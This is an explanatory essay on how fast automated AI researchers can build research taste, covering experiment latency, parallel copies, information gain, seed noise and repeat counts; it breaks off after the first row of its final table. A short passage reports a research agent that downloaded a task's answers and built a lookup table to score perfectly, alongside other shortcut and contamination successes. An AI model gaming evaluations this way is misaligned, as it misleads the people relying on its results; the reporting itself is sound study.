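# How fast automated AI researchers can gain research experience: slow experiments, parallel copies and shared results

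## What an automated researcher learns from experiments

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of a machine-learning scientist. It picks an experiment, writes the code, reads the results and decides what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists building such a system safely as a company goal, and AI already does parts of the job. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps), and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began tracking it.

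Human researchers take years to get good at choosing experiments, and they learn largely by seeing how earlier ones turned out. Thousands of copies of an AI system can work at the same time and share their results, so they might gain the same skill in months. But an experiment can take hours or days, and often nobody can choose the next one sensibly until the results are in. People who study the automation of AI research disagree about how much this waiting would slow the learning.

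### What happens in an experiment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Software sets the weights during a training run, by feeding the model one example after another and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the model's output closer to the desired one. This takes a great deal of simple arithmetic, so it runs on GPUs, chips that do many small calculations at once. From time to time the software saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint, which someone can test or use to resume the run. In an experiment, a researcher changes the data, the model's design or the training code, does a training run with that change, and then runs an evaluation that scores the trained model.

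*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems direct experiments, includes a sample task in which the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researcher must select 500 million of them to train a small model with 33.5 million weights. The score is the model's loss on text it has not seen, averaged over the nine languages. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, so lower is better.

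In their example, the first experiment gives every language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. The pool holds only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the selection runs through the Zulu text more than four times. The training script adjusts the weights after every 256 sequences of 512 tokens and gets through the selection in roughly 3,800 steps. A scoring script then evaluates the final checkpoint and produces a report of nine losses, which is the experiment's result. A crash also counts as a result, because the researcher learns something from it. The second experiment depends on the result of the first. If the Zulu loss is bad, the researcher might suspect the repetition and give Zulu a smaller share next time. If it is good, the obvious next step might be to strip the spam and cookie notices out of the German.

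The experiments involve a small model, which is the object of study, and a large language model, which acts as the researcher. The large model's weights stay fixed while it works, so what it learns is held in its context, the text it has in front of it at a given moment, such as instructions, earlier reports and its own notes. Context length is limited. Jaffe and Sherburn capped theirs at 200,000 tokens, after which the software condensed or dropped the oldest material. A result therefore continues to influence the researcher's choices only if the researcher can still access it or a note about it, or if a developer later trains new weights on it. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) argues that current research agents have no systematic way to use the experiments they have already run.

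An operator runs many copies of a model by loading the same weights onto many machines. Every copy starts with the same knowledge and habits, then builds up its own context. Only the copy that ran the Zulu experiment has the nine losses in its context, until a shared record or some other channel passes them to the others. A fleet is a group of copies whose experience someone gathers for shared use.

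### Research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the experiments that AI agents propose after reading a recent paper, uses the term more narrowly, to mean judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome. The narrower sense is more useful for studying how fast experience accumulates, so taste here means learned judgment about which experiments are worth running.

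In a simple account by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, research output depends on three factors. Throughput is the number of experiments a researcher completes in a given time. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the researcher draws from each one. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are, which depends on taste and deliberate planning. These factors roughly multiply. If a researcher gets 72 results a month and one in twelve is useful, that makes six useful results. Doubling either the computing power or the share of results that are useful would raise this to twelve.

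Experiments produce findings directly, and they also improve a researcher's taste, which comes from observing experiments or, with some loss, hearing about them. Sourbut adds that taste depreciates like capital. Good intuitions about last year's methods may not apply to this year's, so in a field that moves as fast as machine learning, a researcher needs a steady supply of new results just to keep their taste from declining.

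AI systems start with some research taste, absorbed in training from human writing about research. TasteVal measures how much they have absorbed, at least on small problems. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets reports, while a second AI agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia GPU, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts attempt the eight tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline's score in 20 GPU-hours when the expert needed 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

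GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing power spent on it, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The tasks are also limited: they fit on one GPU, usually take under ten minutes to score and never require the model to choose the problem. Still, the results suggest that models have some taste to build on.

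Sourbut thinks a system needs at least one of three things to get better at choosing experiments than the people it learned from: far more observations, much better learning from each observation, or a lot of deliberation on top of weak taste.

Sourbut expects little from deliberation. Suppose a system thinks harder by generating more proposals and picking the best. If proposal quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in proposals adds less than the one before, and even these gains depend on the system being able to tell which proposal is best. *rTaste* gives reason to doubt that it can. Of 415 proposed experiments, 194 passed as sound, valuable and new, and the agents were less good at judging their own proposals. Sourbut concedes that real reasoning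 can also refine earlier ideas, which might give better results than the bell curve predicts.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this directly by stopping Opus 5.0 from idling between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the same model at its ordinary maximum effort, and it cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true gain.

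Present systems look weakest at learning efficiently from each observation. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that when AI first matches humans at AI research overall, it will probably still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill. It adds that code is abundant but data demonstrating good research taste is scarce. It predicts that AI research will eventually produce better learning methods. Until then, automated researchers will have to rely mostly on far more observations, which many copies can gather in parallel.

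### Results per month and rounds per month

Observations can be counted as results per month or rounds per month. Results per month, or throughput, is the number of outcomes that come back. Rounds per month is the number of times the researcher can choose experiments, run them, read the results and choose again. The two numbers are equal for one researcher running one experiment at a time, so they are easy to confuse. When copies run experiments in parallel, each round returns several results, so results per month exceed rounds per month.

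Suppose each experiment has a latency of ten hours, meaning that ten hours pass between deciding on the experiment and having its result in usable form. In a 30-day month, or 720 hours, one agent that never pauses gets 72 results in 72 rounds. Ten copies, each with its own GPU, get 720 results, still in 72 rounds.

| Set-up | Results per month | Rounds per month |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, ten-hour experiments | 72 | 72 |
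| Ten copies, ten-hour experiments | 720 | 72 |
| A thousand copies, ten-hour experiments | 72,000 | 72 |
| One agent, one-hour experiments | 720 | 720 |

Starting ten copies an hour apart produces a new result every hour, but any experiment that builds on a given result still finishes at least ten hours after it. The longest chain of experiments that fits into the month therefore remains 72.

The second and fourth rows have the same number of results, but they are not equally good. In the language task, ten copies could try ten ways of filtering the German text at once, but any idea prompted by those results has to wait for the next round. The agent with one-hour experiments could have changed course after each one. Sourbut says that running experiments in parallel is worse than running the same number in series, because parallel experiments can't draw on each other. Jaffe and Sherburn make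 the same distinction about computing power, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning and a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round. Their multiplier measures the serial kind.

The ten hours in the example are plausible. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes four agents that ran for more than 30 days, each on its own project, and each completed two to four experiments a day, or 60 to 120 a month. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent spent about ten weeks designing neural networks and did about 130 training runs of five minutes or more, or about 56 a month. The median run took 2.5 hours and the longest took about six days. Experiments on small problems are much faster. The agents in *Scientist World* (2026) ran 25 experiments in 5.4 hours of work on average, or one every 13 minutes.

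*Scientist World* also shows how quickly the total number of experiments outgrows the length of a chain in which each experiment builds on the one before. Its archive holds roughly 6,400 hours of research, which at the average rate is close to 1,200 attempts and 30,000 experiments. But the attempts are independent solutions to fixed problems, so a typical chain can be no longer than about 25 experiments.

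Copies can partly overcome this by sharing results, since each can start its next experiment from what the others have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a demonstration in which nine parallel Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem and posted their findings to a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the task's performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. But if the nine agents shared the work about equally, each worked for about 89 hours, which limits how many rounds of experiments they could have run.

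For comparison, Forethought considers an ordinary job in which 1,000 people record their screens and surroundings. Within four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from, but none of the recordings would follow a project for longer than four months.

Suppose a human researcher sees ten results a week and plans the next batch every Monday, fifty weeks a year for thirty years. That makes 15,000 results in 1,500 rounds. (A real researcher also learns from colleagues and papers, so 15,000 is probably too low.) A thousand copies running ten-hour experiments would pass 15,000 results in less than a week, but they would need almost 21 months to pass 1,500 rounds, and adding another thousand copies would not shorten that. If research taste grows mainly with the number of results, the copies could gain a career's worth of it very quickly. If it grows mainly with the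 number of rounds, the time needed depends on the length of each experiment, and with six-day experiments 1,500 rounds would take nearly 25 years.

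## When an experiment's result is informative

A result is informative if it changes what the researcher should believe or do next. Counting results per month gives every result equal weight, including those that change nothing. Statisticians can estimate how informative a result will be before the experiment runs.

### Expected information gain

Suppose a researcher gives an idea a probability p of working. The usual measure of the researcher's uncertainty is entropy, in units called bits:

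H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, and it falls to zero as either becomes certain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed measuring an experiment by the expected fall in entropy, which is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards across all possible outcomes. Statisticians now call this the expected information gain. The Sandia Labs tutorial *Learning from Experiments* describes it as the average size of the update from old beliefs to new ones.

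In the language task, the researcher might want to know whether stripping spam out of the German text lowers the loss. If one run settles the question, no uncertainty is left afterwards, so the expected information gain equals the entropy beforehand. That is 1 bit if the researcher gave the idea a 50% chance of working, but only about 0.29 bits if they gave it a 5% chance. In the 5% case, a success would yield log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, but it happens only one time in twenty. Each of the other nineteen times, the idea fails and the run yields about 0.07 bits.

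Testing an idea with a 95% chance of working also yields 0.29 bits, and testing one with a 0% or 100% chance yields nothing, because the researcher already knows the outcome. A researcher who runs only experiments that are almost sure to work can therefore have a high success rate and learn very little.

Measuring an experiment in bits ignores the practical value of its result. Lindley applied the measure to problems where the aim is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An experiment with a 5% chance of halving the cost of training may be well worth running, even though it yields few bits on average. The number of bits also depends on what the experimenter already believes. The same experiment can be worth 1 bit to a newcomer and almost nothing to an expert, and once a fleet has pooled a result that settles a question, a second copy gains nothing by testing it again.

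### Noise

One run rarely settles a question, because the same recipe gets different scores each time. Software uses a number called the seed to randomly set the model's initial weights and shuffle the training examples, so a new seed produces a slightly different model. The score also depends on which of the possible questions the test includes, and many language models choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluations of each of nine trained models, with no retraining in between. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy, roughly its typical distance from the average, ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and was largest on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 questions.

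Noise sharply reduces the information in a result. Suppose a researcher thinks two recipes are equally likely to be better, and a noisy comparison picks the right one 75% of the time. After the comparison, the researcher is 75% sure of the winner, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The experiment has yielded 0.19 bits, instead of the 1 bit a noiseless comparison would yield.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing language models further so that the models would reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, and for several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Over three seeds it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. By their account, the check took one additional training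 run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Other measurements varied little across the same three models. The typical length of their reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words, so a single run may be enough for one measurement but uninformative for another.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each source (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They found that the total variation was about as large as the individual improvements researchers were publishing.

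*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats are still uncommon in large training runs. The obvious reason is cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens on one part of its experiments with models of 3 billion weights, so it repeated only the most important configuration. Over three seeds, the measured effect of its method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

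### How many repeats a small gain needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs, n, that each of two recipes needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gain the researcher hopes to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real gain. Because the ratio is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. With σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run. Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ, and its 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per recipe at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end.

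*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives better estimates of σ, based on ten models of 7 billion weights each that differed only in their random starting weights. The last column below applies the formula to these estimates, assuming a gain of one percentage point.

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs per recipe to detect a 1-point gain |
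|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 10,042 | 0.12 | 1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.39 | 4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.87 | 16 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.75 | 65 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.04 | 88 |

A comparison on HumanEval would take 130 runs. At ten hours each, they would keep one agent busy for nearly two months. But repeat runs don't depend on each other, so 130 copies with a GPU each could finish them all in ten hours.

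A less noisy measurement can also make most of the repeats unnecessary. Loss is often less noisy than accuracy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss of a model with 300 million weights. By the same formula, detecting a drop of 0.01 in loss takes 15 runs per recipe, and detecting a drop of 0.02 takes 4.

Researchers often choose training data by trying the candidates on small models and hoping the ranking holds for large ones. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with models trained on 25 datasets. They checked how often the better of two datasets for a 150-million-weight model was also better for a 1-billion-weight model. When they counted correct answers on a set of mathematics problems, the two sizes agreed 51% of the time, barely above chance, because small models solve almost none of the problems.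 When they scored the same models by the probability each gave to the correct answer, agreement rose to 90%. For a researcher who starts at even odds on which dataset is better for the large model, the small-model result provides less than a thousandth of a bit of information with the first measure and about half a bit with the second, from the same training runs.

Heineman and colleagues also found a way to estimate noise from how much scores vary between the last few checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, scores varied by as much as 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model. Tests with more variation between checkpoints also tended to have a larger spread between seeds, so an automated researcher could get a rough idea of the noise without training anything twice.

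### When results overlap

Repeats help less when their errors have a common cause. Suppose a researcher averages n results whose errors all have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two results have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Independent results would give σ²/n, so the effective number of results, meaning the number of independent ones that would be equally good, is

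n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, ten results are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred 9.2 and a thousand 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here, however large n becomes.

A shared test is a common cause of this kind. Madaan and colleagues' figures for ARC Challenge, averaged over training, imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions and 0.8 points from the seed. If a thousand copies train the same recipe with different seeds and test it on the same 1,165 questions, roughly three quarters of the variance is common to all of them. So r is about 0.75, and the thousand scores are worth about 1.3 independent measurements of how well the recipe answers science questions in general.

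The same shared error does much less harm in a comparison. If both recipes face the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), so a high correlation reduces it. This matters for a disagreement about which noise to report. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) warns against using seed runs to judge whether two models differ, because those runs hold the questions fixed. Madaan and colleagues consider the spread between seeds closer to what someone comparing two data mixtures needs. The choice depends on the claim. Seed runs can support the claim that one recipe does better on the questions tested, but a claim about science questions in general also has to allow for the choice of questions.

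The formula for the effective number assumes that every result estimates the same quantity, that all errors are equally large and equally correlated, and that the researcher takes a plain average. Deliberately varying the experiments can break these assumptions in useful ways. If copies use different test questions or separately written code, they share fewer causes of error and r falls. Bouthillier and colleagues found that randomising more sources of variation brought a less compute-intensive estimate of performance closer to the ideal estimate, which takes 51 times as much computing.

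Copies can also test different things. If ten copies each try a different filter on the German text, the formula for averaging doesn't apply, because each copy is answering a different question. How much each result adds then depends on how well the researcher could have predicted it from the others. A thousand varied experiments could provide far more information than ten, though a faulty scoring script would still spoil all of them. Copies start out alike, so they may not vary their experiments much unless someone makes them.

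### Failures, bugs and unexplained successes

A failed idea can be as informative as a successful one if the researcher expected it to work and the measurement was precise enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted before training that the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would beat a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. The selected examples scored 69.5 and the random sample scored 69.0. If each score comes from one run, and runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The result would then be compatible with a true gain of 2 points, or even 10, so it would not support their conclusion that data selection does nothing.

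*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports a failure more usefully, by giving the largest improvement that the 95% interval still allows. For one version of its constraint on the weights, that limit was a reduction in loss of 0.0049 at the smallest of three training budgets and 0.0003 at the largest. Another team can use these limits to decide whether the idea is worth a further run.

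A low score may also have little to do with the idea being tested. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that was predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. The agent gave its model a second quantity to predict during training, and the score dropped. According to the logs, training had used 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and the loss was still falling. The agent then trained a larger model for longer, and the score rose to the level of a bronze medal in the original human competition. Judging by the first score alone, the agent could reasonably have dropped a good idea. What it learned about this model is specific to the project, but checking whether training has finished is useful in almost any project.

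Suppose a researcher doubles the length of the training sequences and the run crashes because the GPU runs out of memory. If the researcher had put the chance of a crash at 50%, the crash provides 1 bit of information about the machine but none about whether longer sequences would lower the loss. The result immediately helps the current project by ruling out every longer sequence length. It helps later projects only while the researcher keeps using similar models and hardware.

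Repeating a run with the same seed and software should give the same score, so it can only confirm that the set-up is reproducible. A repeat with a new seed is informative if the original result was in doubt. The Greek repeat was far more informative, because it showed how large a difference in score has to be before a researcher should believe it. Knowing this improves the researcher's judgment of similar comparisons later, although Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that they measured the 7.7-point range on one configuration of one model family.

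Lindley's measure handles bugs less well because it assumes the researcher knows how results are produced. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that reported a perfect loss of 0.0. The agent had stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect whole numbers, so the function returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted. The score carried no information about the model, but an agent that believed it would make a large update in the wrong direction and keep the faulty program as its best attempt from then on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that inconsistent evaluation stalled their agent's search.

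A strange score becomes informative once someone finds the bug behind it. The details of the fix matter only to that project, but researchers on other projects can also learn to suspect perfect scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caught one error because a failure rate dropped suddenly from 24% to 1.1%. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning, and four GPUs had spent four hours testing the wrong condition. The two researchers now recommend measuring a known baseline again on the same day as any new result.

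A team can keep using a recipe that works without knowing why it works, but such a success adds little to research taste. Nobody knows which part to try again elsewhere, and the recipe may not have caused the success at all. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their system on 20 research tasks, it beat the best published result on 11. They then read all the code and found that 5 of the 11 successes involved contaminated data, shortcuts or models with an unfair head start. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. The legitimate successes often combined several techniques, and finding out which ones mattered would take further runs, each with one technique removed.

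## How long one experiment takes

An experiment's latency has several parts:

latency = thinking and coding + queueing + data preparation + training + evaluation + logging

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation for trials in which AI agents try to improve existing training programs. One of their tasks was Parameter Golf, a public leaderboard for small language models. Each trial allowed ten minutes to train a model on eight H100s and up to ten more to evaluate it. An agent working alone completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 26.5 minutes, so training took at most 38% of the average trial.

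Thinking and coding can be very quick. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent typically needed less than a minute to edit the code and a few seconds to interpret a result. Queueing times were much less predictable. The agent shared a cluster with other users, and waiting for a free GPU was often the longest part of an experiment cycle.

Researchers can often prepare data once and use it for many experiments. For one task, Ning and colleagues put the training text and evaluation files in place before the search began. An experiment that changes the data, such as one that removes spam from the German text, has to repeat some of the preparation.

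Evaluation takes longer when a model has to write long answers to many questions. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents train a small language model, and a full evaluation typically took 26 minutes.

Logging includes noticing that a job has ended. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents without specific instructions tend to check a job's output at fixed intervals. If an agent checks once an hour, a crash goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. Restarting the job adds to the delay. In many systems for reinforcement learning (training a model on its own scored attempts at a task), even a trivial change to the scoring means waiting 5 to 10 minutes for the software to reload the model.

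### From half a minute to several months

Training time varies far more than the other parts. Ning and colleagues' agents also worked on a program that trains an image classifier in about 26 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each trial used ten seeds, so it would take more than four minutes if the runs went one after another. A third task, with a larger language model, had a limit of 90 minutes. The agents in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) had 30 minutes to train each image classifier.

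These are mostly time limits that people chose so that agents would get results quickly. They show how fast an experiment can be, but many research questions need longer runs.

Reinforcement learning is usually slower, because the model has to produce many attempts before each adjustment to its weights, and the software often waits for the longest one. Fu and colleagues say that a single experiment often lasts more than 10 hours and sometimes several days. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), training a model with 14 billion weights took about 85 hours on eight processors. The team repeated its experiments with three seeds on a model half that size, but found that doing the same for the larger model would take too much computation. The training runs in *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) took about seven days for models with 1.5 billion weights and about ten days for models with 7 and 32 billion.

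The training runs that produce the most capable models take months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 90 days for xAI's Grok 3 and 133 days for LG's EXAONE 4.0, both from 2025.

| Experiment | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 26 seconds | Ning and colleagues |
| Small language model, Parameter Golf | 10 minutes, plus up to 10 for evaluation | Ning and colleagues |
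| Agent-designed image classifier | 30 minutes at most | *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* |
| Reinforcement learning, 4 billion weights | 1.6 hours (typical job) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Image classifier design over ten weeks | 2.5 hours (median), 6 days (longest) | *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* |
| Reinforcement learning for agents | Often over 10 hours, sometimes days | Fu and colleagues |
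| Reinforcement learning, 14 billion weights | 85 hours | *Elastic Horizon* |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | 7 to 10 days | *Anti-Length Shift* |
| Grok 3 | 90 days | Epoch AI |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 133 days | Epoch AI |

There are economic reasons not to let a run go on much longer than this. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years achieves an amount of effective computing proportional to

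L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the computing power a given sum buys grows 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and 1/g is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own median estimate of the longest sensible run is also 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. An earlier version of the analysis, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

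Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach the limit around 2027. But the four models in its table that used the most computing power, released between March 2023 and February 2025, each trained for 89 to 100 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computing power as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days, so developers seem to have relied on more and faster chips. The newest entry in the table is from July 2025, so training times may have changed since.

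A researcher who had to wait for each 90-day run to finish before choosing the next would see four results a year. Almost all of an automated researcher's experience therefore has to come from much shorter runs, which help only if their findings hold at larger scale.

### Ten weeks of experiments by one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, from August 2026, shows how these waits add up over a long project. Two researchers at University College Dublin asked a single language model to design an image classifier that could only compare channels, the different features a network detects. Most similar designs compare different positions in a picture. The researchers chose this kind of classifier partly because the agent could not simply copy a known recipe.

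The agent could edit code, run experiments and, from the second phase on, search the research literature. It kept a log of every idea and result. It ran one experiment at a time, because the researchers thought parallel experiments would make it harder to tell what had caused a change in the score. After submitting a job the agent stopped, and a small program restarted it when the job ended. People wrote the brief, decided when to move to a harder set of images and occasionally changed the instructions. They also spent one or two hours a day checking for malfunctions.

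The agent submitted roughly 150 jobs in about ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. Queueing and training took up about 90% of the elapsed time, and the agent was active for the other 10%. About 130 of the runs were substantial, an average of one every 13 hours or slightly less, which is about five times the length of the median run.

A few long runs account for much of this difference. Most of the GPU-hours went to long validation runs on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The longest run took six days. If it used two GPUs, as jobs in the ImageNet phase did, it took about 290 GPU-hours, or 12% of the total.

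The totals also limit how much of the waiting could have been queueing. No job used more than two GPUs, so if the jobs never overlapped, 2,400 GPU-hours took at least 1,200 hours to run. Ten weeks is 1,680 hours, and the agent was active for about 170 of them, which leaves roughly 300 hours for queueing, less than a fifth of the project. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that a private cluster with no queue would have saved about two weeks at most.

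After each run, the agent compared the accuracy with that of its best design so far. It kept the change if accuracy had improved, undid it if not, and logged a short interpretation either way. The first change, which added a standard component, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 percentage points, about 80% of the agent's total improvement on that dataset.

Progress then slowed. Six of the last 29 ideas in the first phase succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points. On ImageNet, 2 of 18 ideas succeeded, adding 0.26 points in total. Some of the smaller gains were probably noise. The agent kept one change because it raised accuracy by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, and the researchers had no budget to repeat every accepted experiment with new seeds.

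The agent often followed a success with an experiment to find which part had helped. It learned less from failures. It never returned to a design it had discarded, and after a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several rounds. Near the end it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same design. The researchers attribute most of this caution to the rule of either keeping or undoing each change, but they tried only one workflow, so they could not test that explanation.

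Some of what the agent learned from small runs was wrong for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, it gained 0.68 points by turning off a technique that blends training images. With a model nearly four times as large and 100 image categories instead of 10, turning blending back on gained 0.77 points. The agent did not recheck its settings at the larger scale until a person told it to.

### Amdahl's law

Automated researchers may come to think much faster than they do now. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

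1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The factor never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign were active for about 9% of the elapsed time. If the remaining 91% was unavoidable waiting, infinitely fast thinking would shorten the cycle by a factor of only 1/0.91, or about 1.1. Even 1.1 is too high, because the 9% includes time spent running commands. Reasoning alone took 3.6%, which gives a factor of 1.04. Halving the waiting time would instead shorten the cycle by a factor of about 1.8.

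The length of an experiment limits how much faster thinking can speed up research, so faster thinking is most useful in research that can rely on very short runs. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to plan an experiment and write the code, and the only other delay is training. Instant thinking would shorten the cycle by a factor of 24 with a 26-second run, 2 with a ten-minute run, and 1.07 with a 2.5-hour run.

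One reply to this argument is that an agent can work on other experiments while a job runs. Amdahl's law, as applied here, describes a single chain of experiments, and an agent that is active for 9% of each cycle has time to manage about eleven such chains. Zhou and colleagues' agents did keep several jobs going, and GPUs were idle for lack of work from their agents for less than 1% of the available GPU-hours. An agent with spare GPUs but no spare time could manage more chains by thinking faster.

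Running experiments in parallel increases results per month, but a chain of experiments that build on each other still advances only as fast as each one finishes. Fu and colleagues describe a system in which a leader agent plans a batch of experiments, worker agents run them on different machines, and the leader plans the next batch from the results. A study typically takes several days and has two to five stages. Unless the leader acts on partial results, it can change direction only between stages, however many machines it has.

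The other reply is that the 91% isn't fixed, because better thinking can reduce the waiting. An agent could check its code more carefully before a long run, which might have saved the four hours that Kirouane and Petrocheilos's GPUs spent testing the wrong condition. It could choose a smaller model or a less noisy measurement, or stop an unpromising run early. It could also shorten a run by spreading it over more GPUs, but only down to a minimum length.

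Better software can also save a lot of time. Fu and colleagues noticed that their training system kept reprocessing the same text when an agent's task had many steps. Removing the repetition cut the time for each update of the weights from 36 minutes to just under 6, with no visible loss in the quality of training. People designed that improvement, but agents have found smaller ones. In one of Ning and colleagues' experiments, an agent discovered that the training program was using a slow routine for attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another. It switched to a faster routine, and agents used the time saved in later trials to train on more text, which made the experiments more useful but no shorter.

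### What five AI researchers expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had that employee's skills and thought 30 times faster than a human, so the company did 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, the computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

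Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up. Waiting for computing power is a slightly different problem from long running times, since more GPUs would clear a backlog without necessarily shortening a six-day run.

All five researchers still expected AI progress to speed up, by a factor of between 2 and 20 in Forethought's summary. The table gives each researcher's answer, with the factor calculated from the number of years they named.

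| Researcher | Progress with automation | Implied factor | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4 to 5 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5 | 15% | 5% |
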